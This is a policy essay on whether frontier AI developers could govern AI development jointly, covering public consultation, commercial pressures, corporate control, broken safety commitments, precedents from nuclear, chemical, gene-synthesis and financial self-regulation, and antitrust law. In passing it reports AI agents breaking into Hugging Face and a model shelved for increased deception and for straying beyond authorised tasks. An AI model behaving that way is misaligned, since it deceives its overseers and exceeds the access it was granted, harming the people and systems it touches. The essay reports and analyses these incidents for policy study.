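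This is a little unfair to Amodei, who also called on governments to make embedded evaluators compulsory and has since turned to legislation. But it is a strong objection to any consortium that relies on inspectors its members can dismiss. Karpf's remedy, in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), is to hold companies liable when their products hack websites, strictly enough that they slow themselves down. Liability should work well for harms on the scale of the Hugging Face break-in, but it would do much less to prevent a catastrophe so large that no company could pay for it.

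### Asking the public

Developers have also tried to get some public authority by asking people what they want. OpenAI's leadership wrote in a 2023 note on superintelligence that people around the world should decide democratically on the limits and default behaviour of AI systems, and admitted that they did not yet know how to arrange this. Days later OpenAI announced Democratic Inputs to AI, a programme offering ten $100,000 grants for experiments in public decision-making, and nearly 1,000 teams applied.

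OpenAI chose the winning teams, and the teams found their own participants. One of them, the Meaning Alignment Institute, recruited a representative sample of 500 Americans and asked them how ChatGPT should respond in difficult conversations, such as one with a user considering an abortion. Participants explained what they would want the model to pay attention to and judged which values were wiser in that situation. About 89 per cent thought the result was fair, even if it did not favour their own value.

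OpenAI said from the start that the experiments would not bind it, at least for the time being. In January 2024 it announced a team to build public input into its models. In 2025 it asked more than 1,000 people to judge model responses and compared their views with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. It then changed the Spec in some of the places where participants disagreed with it, but OpenAI decided which objections to accept.

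Anthropic went further by training a model on the public's answers. For Collective Constitutional AI, in 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, recruited about 1,000 Americans who were broadly representative in age, gender, income and region. They voted on rules for a chatbot and could propose their own, using Polis, software that finds statements on which otherwise divided groups agree. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. Anthropic turned the most widely supported statements into a constitution, a list of principles for training a model.

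About half of the public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own, and it put more weight on objectivity and accessibility. A small model trained on it performed as well in tests of language and mathematics as one trained on Anthropic's principles, and showed less social bias. But this model was experimental, and the clearest effect on a product came in 2024, when Anthropic added a principle on disability rights from the project to Claude 3's constitution.

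These projects show that ordinary people can give developers sensible and usable instructions. But both companies asked only how a chatbot should behave, not about pace, access, decisive uses or shutdown. The participants in Anthropic's project were also all American, so even a binding vote would have left out most of the people a world-altering system would affect.

Consultation is also not accountability in Buchanan and Keohane's sense, because the participants could not penalize a company that ignored them. Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) similarly places consultation fourth from the bottom of eight rungs and classes it as tokenism when it is all that people get. Consultation can still change a company's decision, and a company that publishes the results may find them embarrassing to ignore, but the participants are only advisers because they can neither dismiss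 the decision-makers nor overrule them.

A company can grant the power to overrule it and then take that power back. In 2009 Facebook, now part of Meta, promised to treat a user vote on its policies as binding if at least 30 per cent of active users took part. In 2012 it proposed abolishing these votes and held a vote on the proposal. About 88 per cent of the 669,000 people who took part opposed it, but the result would have been binding only if around 300 million had voted, so Facebook went ahead. A public right to overrule a consortium would need to rest on a law that the members could not repeal.

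## Would commercial interests distort their decisions?

If nobody outside a consortium can overrule it, what its members stand to gain matters a great deal, and the sums are enormous. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's prospectus for investors, reports that Anthropic's revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45 per cent from the previous quarter.

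Money on this scale can influence a decision even if nobody is greedy or dishonest. A developer earns money by releasing a model, loses customers if it waits while rivals release theirs, and profits from rules that keep competitors out.

### How money pulls on a decision

Brian Israel, a lawyer at Anthropic, told TIME that there is a "very clear economic advantage to time in the market" with the best model. He added that the longer researchers test a model, the more confident they become that launching it is safe, so launching early and testing thoroughly are at least theoretically in tension. If a new model raised Anthropic's sales by 10%, each extra month of testing would cost the company about $560 million in revenue at the third-quarter rate.

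Anthropic also has to pay for computing power that it ordered in advance. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that commitments of about $70.7 billion fall due in the twelve months from the end of September. That is slightly more than four times the company's third-quarter revenue. Anthropic has the cash to pay, but a company that orders capacity so far ahead needs its sales to keep growing.

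The fear of falling behind is just as strong. As Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus, the company's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, and it told investors it would lose to its rivals if it failed to achieve this. It will slow down only if the whole industry does.

Rules can be profitable for large companies because they often cost a small company nearly as much as a large one. A compulsory audit costing $100 million a year would take about 0.15 per cent of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter rate, and half the revenue of a start-up with sales of $200 million. Critics suspect the large developers of wanting such rules. Axios reported that David Sacks called Amodei's November plan for legislation "regulatory capture", in which an interest gains control of a body meant to be independent of it. Karpf complains that Amodei wants the government to impose on everyone the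 testing and auditing that Anthropic already does.

But a rule can protect both the public and its sponsor, so it is more useful to ask whether the rule would burden the sponsor. Compulsory audits would be a small burden on Anthropic, but Amodei also proposes limiting the speed of self-improvement, which Anthropic's business plan depends on.

Joint control would largely remove each member's fear of falling behind the others, since they would all wait together. It would also help them keep competitors out. One developer can do little to stop a newcomer, but five that agreed on standards could design them around their own methods, and those that own data centres could refuse to rent to anyone who didn't comply.

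A joint slowdown could be profitable, because members would train fewer expensive models and sell the existing ones for longer. Amodei argues that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Companies might therefore accept such a deal, but outsiders would also have reason to check that the slowdown is really about safety.

### One release decision

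A hypothetical developer worth $1.5 trillion has finished a profitable but risky model. It can release the model now or spend six months making it safe. Releasing now would earn it an extra $20 billion, of which $8 billion comes from selling sooner and $12 billion from customers who would otherwise buy from rivals. If something goes wrong, the model will do $10 trillion of damage and bankrupt the company.

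The public's payoff is different. The developer's $12 billion is not a gain to the public, because its rivals lose the same amount. But having the model sooner would give customers $22 billion of benefit beyond what they pay. The public therefore gains $30 billion from an early release and risks losing $10 trillion.

Waiting is worthwhile when the chance of disaster multiplied by the possible loss is greater than the gain from releasing now.

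| Whose payoff | Gain from releasing now | Possible loss | Wait if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's, if rivals will not wait | $20 billion | $1.5 trillion | 1.3% |
| The developer's, if all members wait | $8 billion | $1.5 trillion | 0.5% |
| The public's | $30 billion | $10 trillion | 0.3% |

At a risk of 1 per cent, competition would push the developer into a release it would rather delay, and a consortium could prevent this. At 0.4 per cent, the developer would want to release the model even if every rival waited, although the public would be better off without the release. These numbers are invented, but the gap between the last two rows has a real cause, which is that a company cannot lose more than it is worth. Insurance would not close the gap. Anthropic warned investors that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident,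 as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

The other members' votes would not reliably correct the developer's bias. They would lose $12 billion in sales if the model were released, which would give them a reason to reject it even if it were safe. They might also approve a risky model because they will want the same leniency for theirs next year. Google, which holds about 13.4 per cent of Anthropic according to Zinner, would also be voting partly on how the decision would affect its investment.

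### Who can overrule management?

A company's managers feel these pressures most directly, so it matters whether anyone above them can refuse a profitable release.

On paper, OpenAI has the strongest check against commercial pressure. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the company, and the Foundation's safety committee can halt a release even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. On questions of safety and security, the company's certificate of incorporation requires directors to consider only its mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' profits. The attorneys general of California and Delaware insisted on much of this before they let OpenAI restructure in October 2025, and they can intervene if the Foundation neglects its mission.

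The OpenAI Foundation's directors mostly oversee themselves, because the Foundation appointed all but one of them to the company's board, according to Fried and Reiter (2026) in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. The safety committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board, which helps. But the Foundation held about 26 per cent of the company after the restructuring, so a veto that hurt OpenAI's value would reduce the Foundation's wealth.

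Legal power may also be hard to use. In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Altman, apparently in part over safety, and about 700 of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. The board took him back within days, and most of its members left. Fried and Reiter argue that such boards can do too much as well as too little, and that the attempt to remove Altman may have made OpenAI less safe, because several of its most safety-minded researchers later left.

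Investors could also press for weaker controls. Jesse Fried told Fortune (2026) that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the 2025 terms if its structure made it difficult to go public at a reasonable valuation. This is speculation, but the restructuring came after SoftBank had made new funding conditional on OpenAI removing its cap on investors' profits.

Anthropic divides control between its founders and a trust. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, currently four of seven directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026). A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1 per cent of the general vote, enough to choose the other three directors. Ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote, according to the filing as quoted in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure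 borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

Anthropic describes its trustees as financially disinterested, which makes them more independent than OpenAI's Foundation. The trustees, who include former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, choose their own successors. But they have no authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. To stop a release, they would have to persuade the directors or replace some of them.

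Mowshowitz concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Employees have a special class of shares for this kind of vote, which Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. Employees who also own ordinary shares would have a financial interest in the result.

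Anthropic (2026) announced that it completed its flotation on November 20 at $83 a share. The company expects to keep about $117 billion from the flotation and a private sale of shares to its suppliers and other technology companies. That much cash makes a delayed release easier to afford, and the new shareholders cannot vote the founders out. But each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $21 billion at that day's closing price. All seven have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares, which would still leave each with more than $4 billion in shares.

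Suppliers have a different kind of influence. Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Microsoft all bought non-voting shares in Anthropic, and suppliers also have contracts that govern when Anthropic can draw on financing or what happens if it fails to pay its rent. Zinner cautions that having these rights doesn't show that anyone has used them to pressure Anthropic.

Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX have nothing like the Foundation or the trust. Larry Page and Sergey Brin control just over half of Alphabet's votes through shares that carry ten votes each. DeepMind spent years negotiating for more independence from Google, but *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that the talks had failed. Zuckerberg controls about 61 per cent of the votes at Meta.

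Musk controls SpaceX, and with it xAI, through shares with extra votes. SpaceX raised $75 billion when it went public in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, but this did not give the new investors control. xAI started as a benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to serve the public as well as its shareholders, but CNBC reported that it had dropped this status by May 2024. Musk could hold back a dangerous model at great expense, but shareholders also could not outvote him if he wanted to release one.

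About two dozen founders, trustees and Foundation directors have the last word at the five leading developers. Most are well protected from angry investors, but many have fortunes that depend on the outcome of their decisions. A consortium of these companies would inherit both the protection and the financial stake.

### Promises under pressure

The developers' record gives some idea of how they behave when safety costs them money. In 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing their models and protecting the model weights, and nine more companies joined later. Wang, Huang and colleagues used a detailed rubric based on the commitments to score all sixteen companies on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3 per cent, but the average was 54 per cent. Another version of the study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments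 to the White House?*, reported an overall average of 52 per cent. The average for securing model weights was 17 per cent, with eleven companies scoring zero.

These scores measure disclosure, so a company that guarded its weights well but kept quiet about it would score badly. Some of the zeros probably reflect secrecy rather than neglect, since theft of the weights would hurt the company itself. The study also can't show that commercial pressure caused the low scores, but it does show that companies often gave the public too little information to check the promises they had made publicly. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* noted that no binding US rule ensured the companies would follow through.

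The effect of competition is much clearer in Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitment to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. The commitment had been part of its safety policy since 2023. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Anthropic would no longer hold back work on a dangerous model if a competitor had released a comparable or better one. Anthropic argued that stopping alone would help nobody if less careful developers carried on. That may be true, but dropping the commitment is also what the race model predicts a company will do.

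Anthropic's rivals already had similar escape clauses. In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of some protocols might depend on whether others adopted them. In April OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's promise had been stricter, and giving it up moved the company closer to its rivals' policies.

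Other developers have been late in keeping smaller promises. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published its safety documentation only weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, which the company said it was honouring. xAI missed its own May 2025 deadline for finishing its safety framework. These delays were less serious than dropping a commitment to pause, but the promises were also much easier to keep.

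How developers treat employees who raise concerns is harder to judge from outside. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said that an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

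The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was the job. A company may reasonably punish leaks, and outsiders cannot tell whether these were leaks without seeing what the researchers sent. But the researchers also wrote that they feared what the company said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. If they are right, the other members of a consortium would hear less from the people most likely to notice a problem.

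### Restraint that costs money

Developers have also given up revenue. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but Reuters reported on September 28 that the company had shelved the model. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and says its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

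OpenAI shelved a finished model while competing with other developers, which is strong evidence that commercial pressure does not always prevail. But its interests were unusually close to the public's, because few businesses want an agent that deceives them and exceeds its instructions, especially from the company whose agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. The decision is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do with a model that its customers loved but that endangered other people.

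Anthropic gave up business even though the customer wanted its product. It refused to let the US military use its models for every lawful purpose, because this could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Trump said he had ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Nolan reports that Anthropic has since warned investors that the dispute could also drive away other customers. Anthropic also turned away people who would have paid for Mythos Preview when it limited the model to selected companies.

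A developer that withholds a model from customers can still profit from it by using it to write code and design its successor. Mills reported in November that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. This would remove the pressure to release the models, but developers would still want to use them to stay ahead, and fewer outsiders would be able to see what they were doing.

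### A race to the top

Amodei believes that competition can make companies safer. In what he calls a "race to the top", one developer adopts a responsible practice and the others copy it to avoid losing staff or customers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that when candidates join Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

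There is some evidence that developers adopt each other's safety practices. Anthropic published its safety policy in September 2023, OpenAI published one three months later, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Anthropic also let in outside evaluators before the White House Accord asked for external auditors. But these practices cost fairly little, and job candidates can see them. A long pause would cost far more, and in February Anthropic concluded that its rivals would not follow. Clauses that let a company out of its safety commitments also seem to spread between companies about as easily as safety policies do.

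Amodei also acknowledges that a developer can do more to raise its rivals' standards when it leads, but that leading speeds up the whole field. He writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission, and that its record supports the strategy overall, though as the company's chief executive he is not a neutral judge of that record.

Many outsiders have judged it more harshly. On November 18, two days before Anthropic's flotation closed, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories objected that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the February decision. The Next Web reported that signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The organisers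 had counted more than 1,000 signatures by November 24.

The complaint has some merit, since Anthropic's own prospectus supports it. It also applies to OpenAI, which warns about powerful AI while competing with Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI to build it. In his November essay, Amodei defends carrying on by arguing that stopping is infeasible, that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that it can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent, according to Nolan, so a great deal depends on his judgement of when to stop.

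A consortium could make it easier for all its members to stop, but it could also weaken competition between them on safety. No company can attract staff with a safety practice that every member has to follow. If changing the common standard took four votes out of five, two reluctant members could block any improvement. The standard would therefore need to be a minimum that each company could exceed, including by refusing a release that the others had approved.

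## How have other industries fared when they governed themselves?

Several industries have set common standards for their members, with very mixed results. Jennifer Nash compared the environmental codes of American trade associations and found that such codes appear in industries that the public and the government distrust or consider inherently unsafe. Frontier AI has much the same reputation, so these industries' experience is a reasonable guide to what its developers could achieve together.

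### Chemicals

In December 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so careless firms damaged the reputation of careful ones. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care and made it compulsory for members.

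Responsible Care's six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. A firm had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but it decided by how much and could arguably comply by using less office paper. Each firm assessed its own progress. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a firm for falling short.

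King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether this worked. They used the emissions data that factories must report to the US government, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Of these firms, 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and predicted each facility's emissions from its size and its branch of the industry. They counted a facility as dirty if it emitted more than predicted.

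Members of Responsible Care polluted more than comparable non-members and improved no faster. In some statistical models they improved more slowly, but this difference was no longer significant once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms. It is safest to conclude that they found no benefit, not that the programme did harm. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, so a member could have pointed to impressive progress that Responsible Care had not caused.

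A programme without penalties can appeal to poor performers because they have the most to gain from a respectable label. Membership also makes firms look alike from outside, which King and Lenox call a "smoke screen", so a member can adopt the paperwork and skip the effort. Their data on Responsible Care fit the problem of members skipping the effort better than the problem of attracting poor performers. The programme began with the association's existing members, and firms that joined later were no dirtier than those already there, so it may not have drawn in many new polluters. But it did little to reform the polluters who were already members.

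In two later papers, both from 2013, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found that members' plants emitted about 16 per cent more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants, but that membership cut accidents by around two-thirds. One possible reason for the difference is that accidents make the news and embarrass every member, while few people notice routine emissions.

By 2002 the association had tightened the programme by replacing the old codes with a new management system and adding a compulsory security programme with third-party verification, according to the industry's reply to the research in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

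### Nuclear power

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, in March 1979 frightened every American company with a reactor. "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee," the head of Detroit Edison told his fellow chief executives. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), a history of the period, takes its title from this idea. An accident at one company's plant threatened all the others because the public could have given up nuclear power altogether and relied on other sources of electricity, such as coal or gas. In December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to police themselves.

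The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill (2011), in *Changing Business as Usual*, described how INPO then worked. Every two years a team of about 20 people, some permanent staff and some on loan from other utilities, inspected each nuclear site. They spent two weeks at the plant and several more on preparation and review. INPO graded the site from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). About 40 per cent of sites received a 1, and none had received a 5 since the late 1980s. Once a year INPO's president showed all the grades only to the chief executives, at a meeting where any executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain why.

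One chief executive called this "management by embarrassment", according to Taylor and Wolak's *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (2012). The utilities' mutual insurer added financial pressure by charging sites with good grades lower premiums. It covers essentially all nuclear utility property in the United States, according to Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024). A utility that left INPO would have had to prove to the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and would have risked losing its cover.

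Federal law also ties the companies together financially. If an accident costs more than the first layer of insurance can pay, the owners of all the other reactors must contribute. An early NRC document capped each contribution at $5 million, and the cap is now more than $150 million per reactor.

INPO's hardest test came at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where some employees were sleeping on the job. INPO's inspectors reported serious problems from December 1984, but several inspections, meetings and stern letters changed little. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down, which INPO has no legal power to do. An INPO panel then criticised the company's management so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs. This established INPO's reputation, but more than two years had passed between its inspectors' first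 reports and the NRC's order.

INPO's power depends heavily on secrecy. It originally sent its reports to the whole industry, but Rees noticed that the writers were softening their criticism because chief executives feared how others might use the reports. INPO now sends each report only to the plant's owner, and its former head James Ellis says this has made discussions more candid. It tells the NRC about serious problems, but the public cannot read the reports. This arrangement can make reactors safer while giving outsiders almost no way to hold INPO to account.

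American reactors produced less than half of their potential output in the early 1970s and almost 91 per cent in 2010, and unplanned shutdowns became rarer. Taylor and Wolak give INPO much of the credit for these improvements, but also credit mergers, better incentives from price regulators and competitive electricity markets. But in 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid, despite years of inspections by INPO and the NRC.

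INPO now has trouble recruiting companies. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. Some of the others said they might join, and an adviser to one said it was too early to commit fully.

NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) sets out changes that reduce the public regulator's baseline inspection hours by 38 per cent. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, has defended fewer inspections partly by pointing to the industry's own safety culture, and told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". That may be true, but utilities have taken INPO seriously partly because the NRC could act on INPO's warnings. Reducing NRC inspections could therefore weaken INPO's inspections, which are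 part of the case for the reduction.

After the Deepwater Horizon blowout of 2010, which killed 11 workers, the oil spill commission wanted oil companies to build something similar. It warned them not to give the job to the American Petroleum Institute, which both wrote the industry's safety standards and lobbied on its behalf. One industry representative had told the commission that the institute's standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", which almost every operator could meet. The government had adopted many of those standards as its own rules. Despite the warning, the industry set up its new safety centre inside the institute in 2011.

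### Gene synthesis

Gene synthesis companies make DNA to order, so a customer could try to buy the parts of a dangerous virus. In 2006 a reporter from *The Guardian* had a piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a London flat. In 2009 five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Its members agreed to screen their customers and to check the complete sequence of every order against a database of regulated pathogens, according to ATUM's *World’s Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*.

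In effect, the consortium controls access to a dangerous capability, as Anthropic and OpenAI did when they restricted their best hacking models. Its members go further than the AI developers by applying a common protocol, but they check one another very little. EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) points out that a company must demonstrate its screening to join, but that nobody requires a retest.

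*Gene synthesis companies establish measures to counter bioterrorism* (European Biotechnology Science and Industry News, 2009) reported that the consortium's five founders claimed 80 per cent of the market. By 2022 the consortium had 23 members. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, also put the members' share at about 80 per cent, and concluded that roughly one order in five probably goes unscreened. These estimates are rough, but they give no sign that the gap in screening has closed.

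The unscreened fifth matters more than its size suggests. Somebody who wants a pathogen will look for a supplier that doesn't screen orders, and the consortium can't stop that supplier from filling an order its members have refused. Suppliers outside the consortium also avoid the cost of screening, so they can charge less than members do.

Screening by the members is imperfect too. In a test published in 2024, Kevin Esvelt's group at MIT, with the FBI's approval, ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers. Thirty-six shipped them, including members of the consortium.

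A later test used AI to redesign dangerous proteins so that their sequences no longer resembled the originals. The screening software missed many of them at first. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* reports that its developers then improved it until it missed only about 3 per cent, and cites this as evidence that the industry can fix problems quickly. That is fair, but an attacker could try many designs. If each had an independent 3 per cent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 50 would succeed is 78 per cent (1 − 0.97^50). In practice the attempts would not be independent, and a customer who kept triggering alarms would attract attention.

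The consortium has also had difficulty measuring how well its screening works. A working group built a prototype set of test sequences to establish a baseline, but *Progress and Prospects for a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set* explains that experts do not always agree on which sequences are dangerous.

Only governments can make companies outside the consortium screen their orders. *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026) describes a bill, introduced by Senator Tom Cotton in January 2026, that would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require screening. The consortium usefully showed that screening was practical before any legislature acted. But by the time Cotton introduced the bill, the consortium had operated for more than 16 years without making screening universal.

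### Terrorist content online

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism in 2017, while European governments were threatening them with legislation. Its members share a database of hashes, which are digital fingerprints of images and videos that at least one member has identified as terrorist material. Other members can automatically check new uploads against the database to find copies, but each platform decides for itself whether to remove them.

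The database can be very useful in an emergency. In March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed part of the attack on Facebook. Facebook removed 1.5 million copies of the video in the first 24 hours and shared hashes of more than 800 altered versions with other members, who could then find those versions faster than they could have alone.

But outsiders cannot inspect the database. The forum publishes totals and categories, which do not reveal whether a particular video is terrorist propaganda or a human rights group's evidence of a war crime. People may never learn that the database contributed to the removal of their posts.

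The legal scholar Evelyn Douek called arrangements like this "content cartels" in her 2020 essay *The Rise of Content Cartels*. She accepts that platforms sometimes need to cooperate, but objects that these arrangements concentrate power over public speech and make it hard to tell who is responsible for a decision. Cooperation can also spread mistakes, because a wrong entry in a shared database can lead every platform to remove a video that some might have kept if they had judged it separately.

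Douek also worries that governments can press companies to suppress speech without passing a law that a court could review. When the forum became a separate non-profit, its first executive director was Nicholas Rasmussen, who had run the US National Counterterrorism Center, and several governments took seats on its advisory committee. Human rights groups objected. The founding companies kept control of the board, and *Wired* reported in 2024 that the forum had rejected an application from TikTok, one of their main competitors.

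### Stockbroking

FINRA, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly want to imitate, has much stronger legal backing than the other bodies. Nearly every firm that sells securities to the American public must join it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, approves most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. People from outside the industry outnumber industry representatives on FINRA's board. FINRA inspects and fines its members, and it can expel a firm, which would put it out of business.

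FINRA still misses a lot of misconduct. A review it commissioned after the 2008 financial crisis found that it had received credible warnings about Allen Stanford's $7 billion fraud from at least five sources, years before the fraud collapsed. In a 2019 paper, the economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found that about 7 per cent of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, and 44 per cent of those who did found new ones in the industry within a year.

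The financial industry has also tried policing itself with much less public supervision. In 2004 the SEC let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The SEC's chairman ended the programme in 2008, after Bear Stearns failed, and called it "fundamentally flawed".

### Which conditions AI developers meet

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the best precedent for the AI developers because it made nuclear utilities accept thorough inspection of a dangerous technology. In most respects the developers are in a weaker position than the utilities, but there are fewer of them, and they have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December.

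Peer inspection would be much harder for AI developers. Nuclear utilities in 1979 mostly served separate regions, so lending an engineer to inspect another company's plant gave away little. Google would be very unlikely to let an OpenAI engineer spend two weeks examining its unreleased models. AI inspectors would need to come mainly from outside the companies, and good ones are expensive. INPO, the nuclear industry's inspection body, matched industry salaries, and its 2010 budget was $99 million, more than six times this year's budget for CAISI, the US government's AI testing center.

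AI developers also have more to gain from taking risks. Public agencies regulated the utilities' prices, which limited the profit from running an unsafe reactor. Taylor and Wolak warn that this protection weakens where owners sell into wholesale markets, because owners have an incentive to delay a shutdown when prices jump, as they can, from around $50 to $3,000 per megawatt-hour. An AI developer with a better model than its rivals has a similar incentive year-round.

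The White House Accord includes no penalties, and a developer expelled from the Frontier Model Forum could keep training models. Insurers could put pressure on developers, as the nuclear insurer does on utilities, but only if they were willing to cover the largest risks, and Anthropic has warned that they may not have the capacity.

The AI industry also has a much weaker public regulator behind it than the nuclear industry does. Every reactor needs a licence from the NRC, which has about 4,000 employees and a $1 billion annual budget, according to Taylor and Wolak. No American developer needs a licence to train a frontier model. The Commerce Department has shown that it can restrict such a model, but it did so case by case.

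It is harder to judge whether AI developers would all suffer for one company's accident. A serious AI disaster could turn the public against all of them, as Three Mile Island did with the nuclear utilities. But a customer who leaves OpenAI after an accident can move to Anthropic the same day, so an accident at one developer may bring customers to its rivals. Taylor and Wolak found that banks feared a common punishment less than utilities did, because people consider finance essential. AI may already be closer to finance than to nuclear power in this respect.

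Responsible Care and INPO were also created only after disasters persuaded competitors to accept common rules. The Hugging Face break-in may have been a less harmful warning of the same kind. If it was not enough to persuade AI developers, it might take a worse incident to do so, and with a world-altering system the first real disaster could be irreversible.

None of these bodies has held authority over a decisive, irreversible act. INPO grades power plants. A gene synthesis company that wrongly refuses an order loses a sale, a platform can restore a video, and a broker barred by FINRA can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. SWIFT, the bank-owned messaging network, came closer when it cut off major banks in Iran and Russia, but it did so to comply with European law.

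## Does antitrust law allow rivals to govern together?

The industry bodies above mostly set rules for how their members worked, not how much they sold. A developer consortium that slowed the advance of AI would be holding back its members' products, and American antitrust law treats few agreements between competitors more harshly. Developers can probably test one another's models and write common safety standards without much legal risk. An agreement to slow down is far riskier, and the more firmly it binds the companies, the greater the risk.

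### Two tests for agreements between competitors

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so the courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. They also require an agreement, so a developer that decides by itself to stop training new models does not break Section 1.

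Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. They reserve the per se rule for a few kinds of agreement, such as those to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, and condemn these without hearing a justification. The choice of test often decides the case. Under the rule of reason, a plaintiff usually has to define a market, show that the defendants have power in it and prove harm, and most plaintiffs fail. Under the per se rule, the plaintiff mainly has to prove that the defendants made the agreement.

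The Justice Department can prosecute the worst antitrust violations as crimes, with prison sentences of up to ten years, and private plaintiffs can recover three times what they lost. If a jury decided that an agreed slowdown had made a $20 monthly subscription worth $2 less, 50 million subscribers would have lost $1.2 billion over a year, and the tripled damages would be $3.6 billion. Each company in the agreement could be liable for the whole sum.

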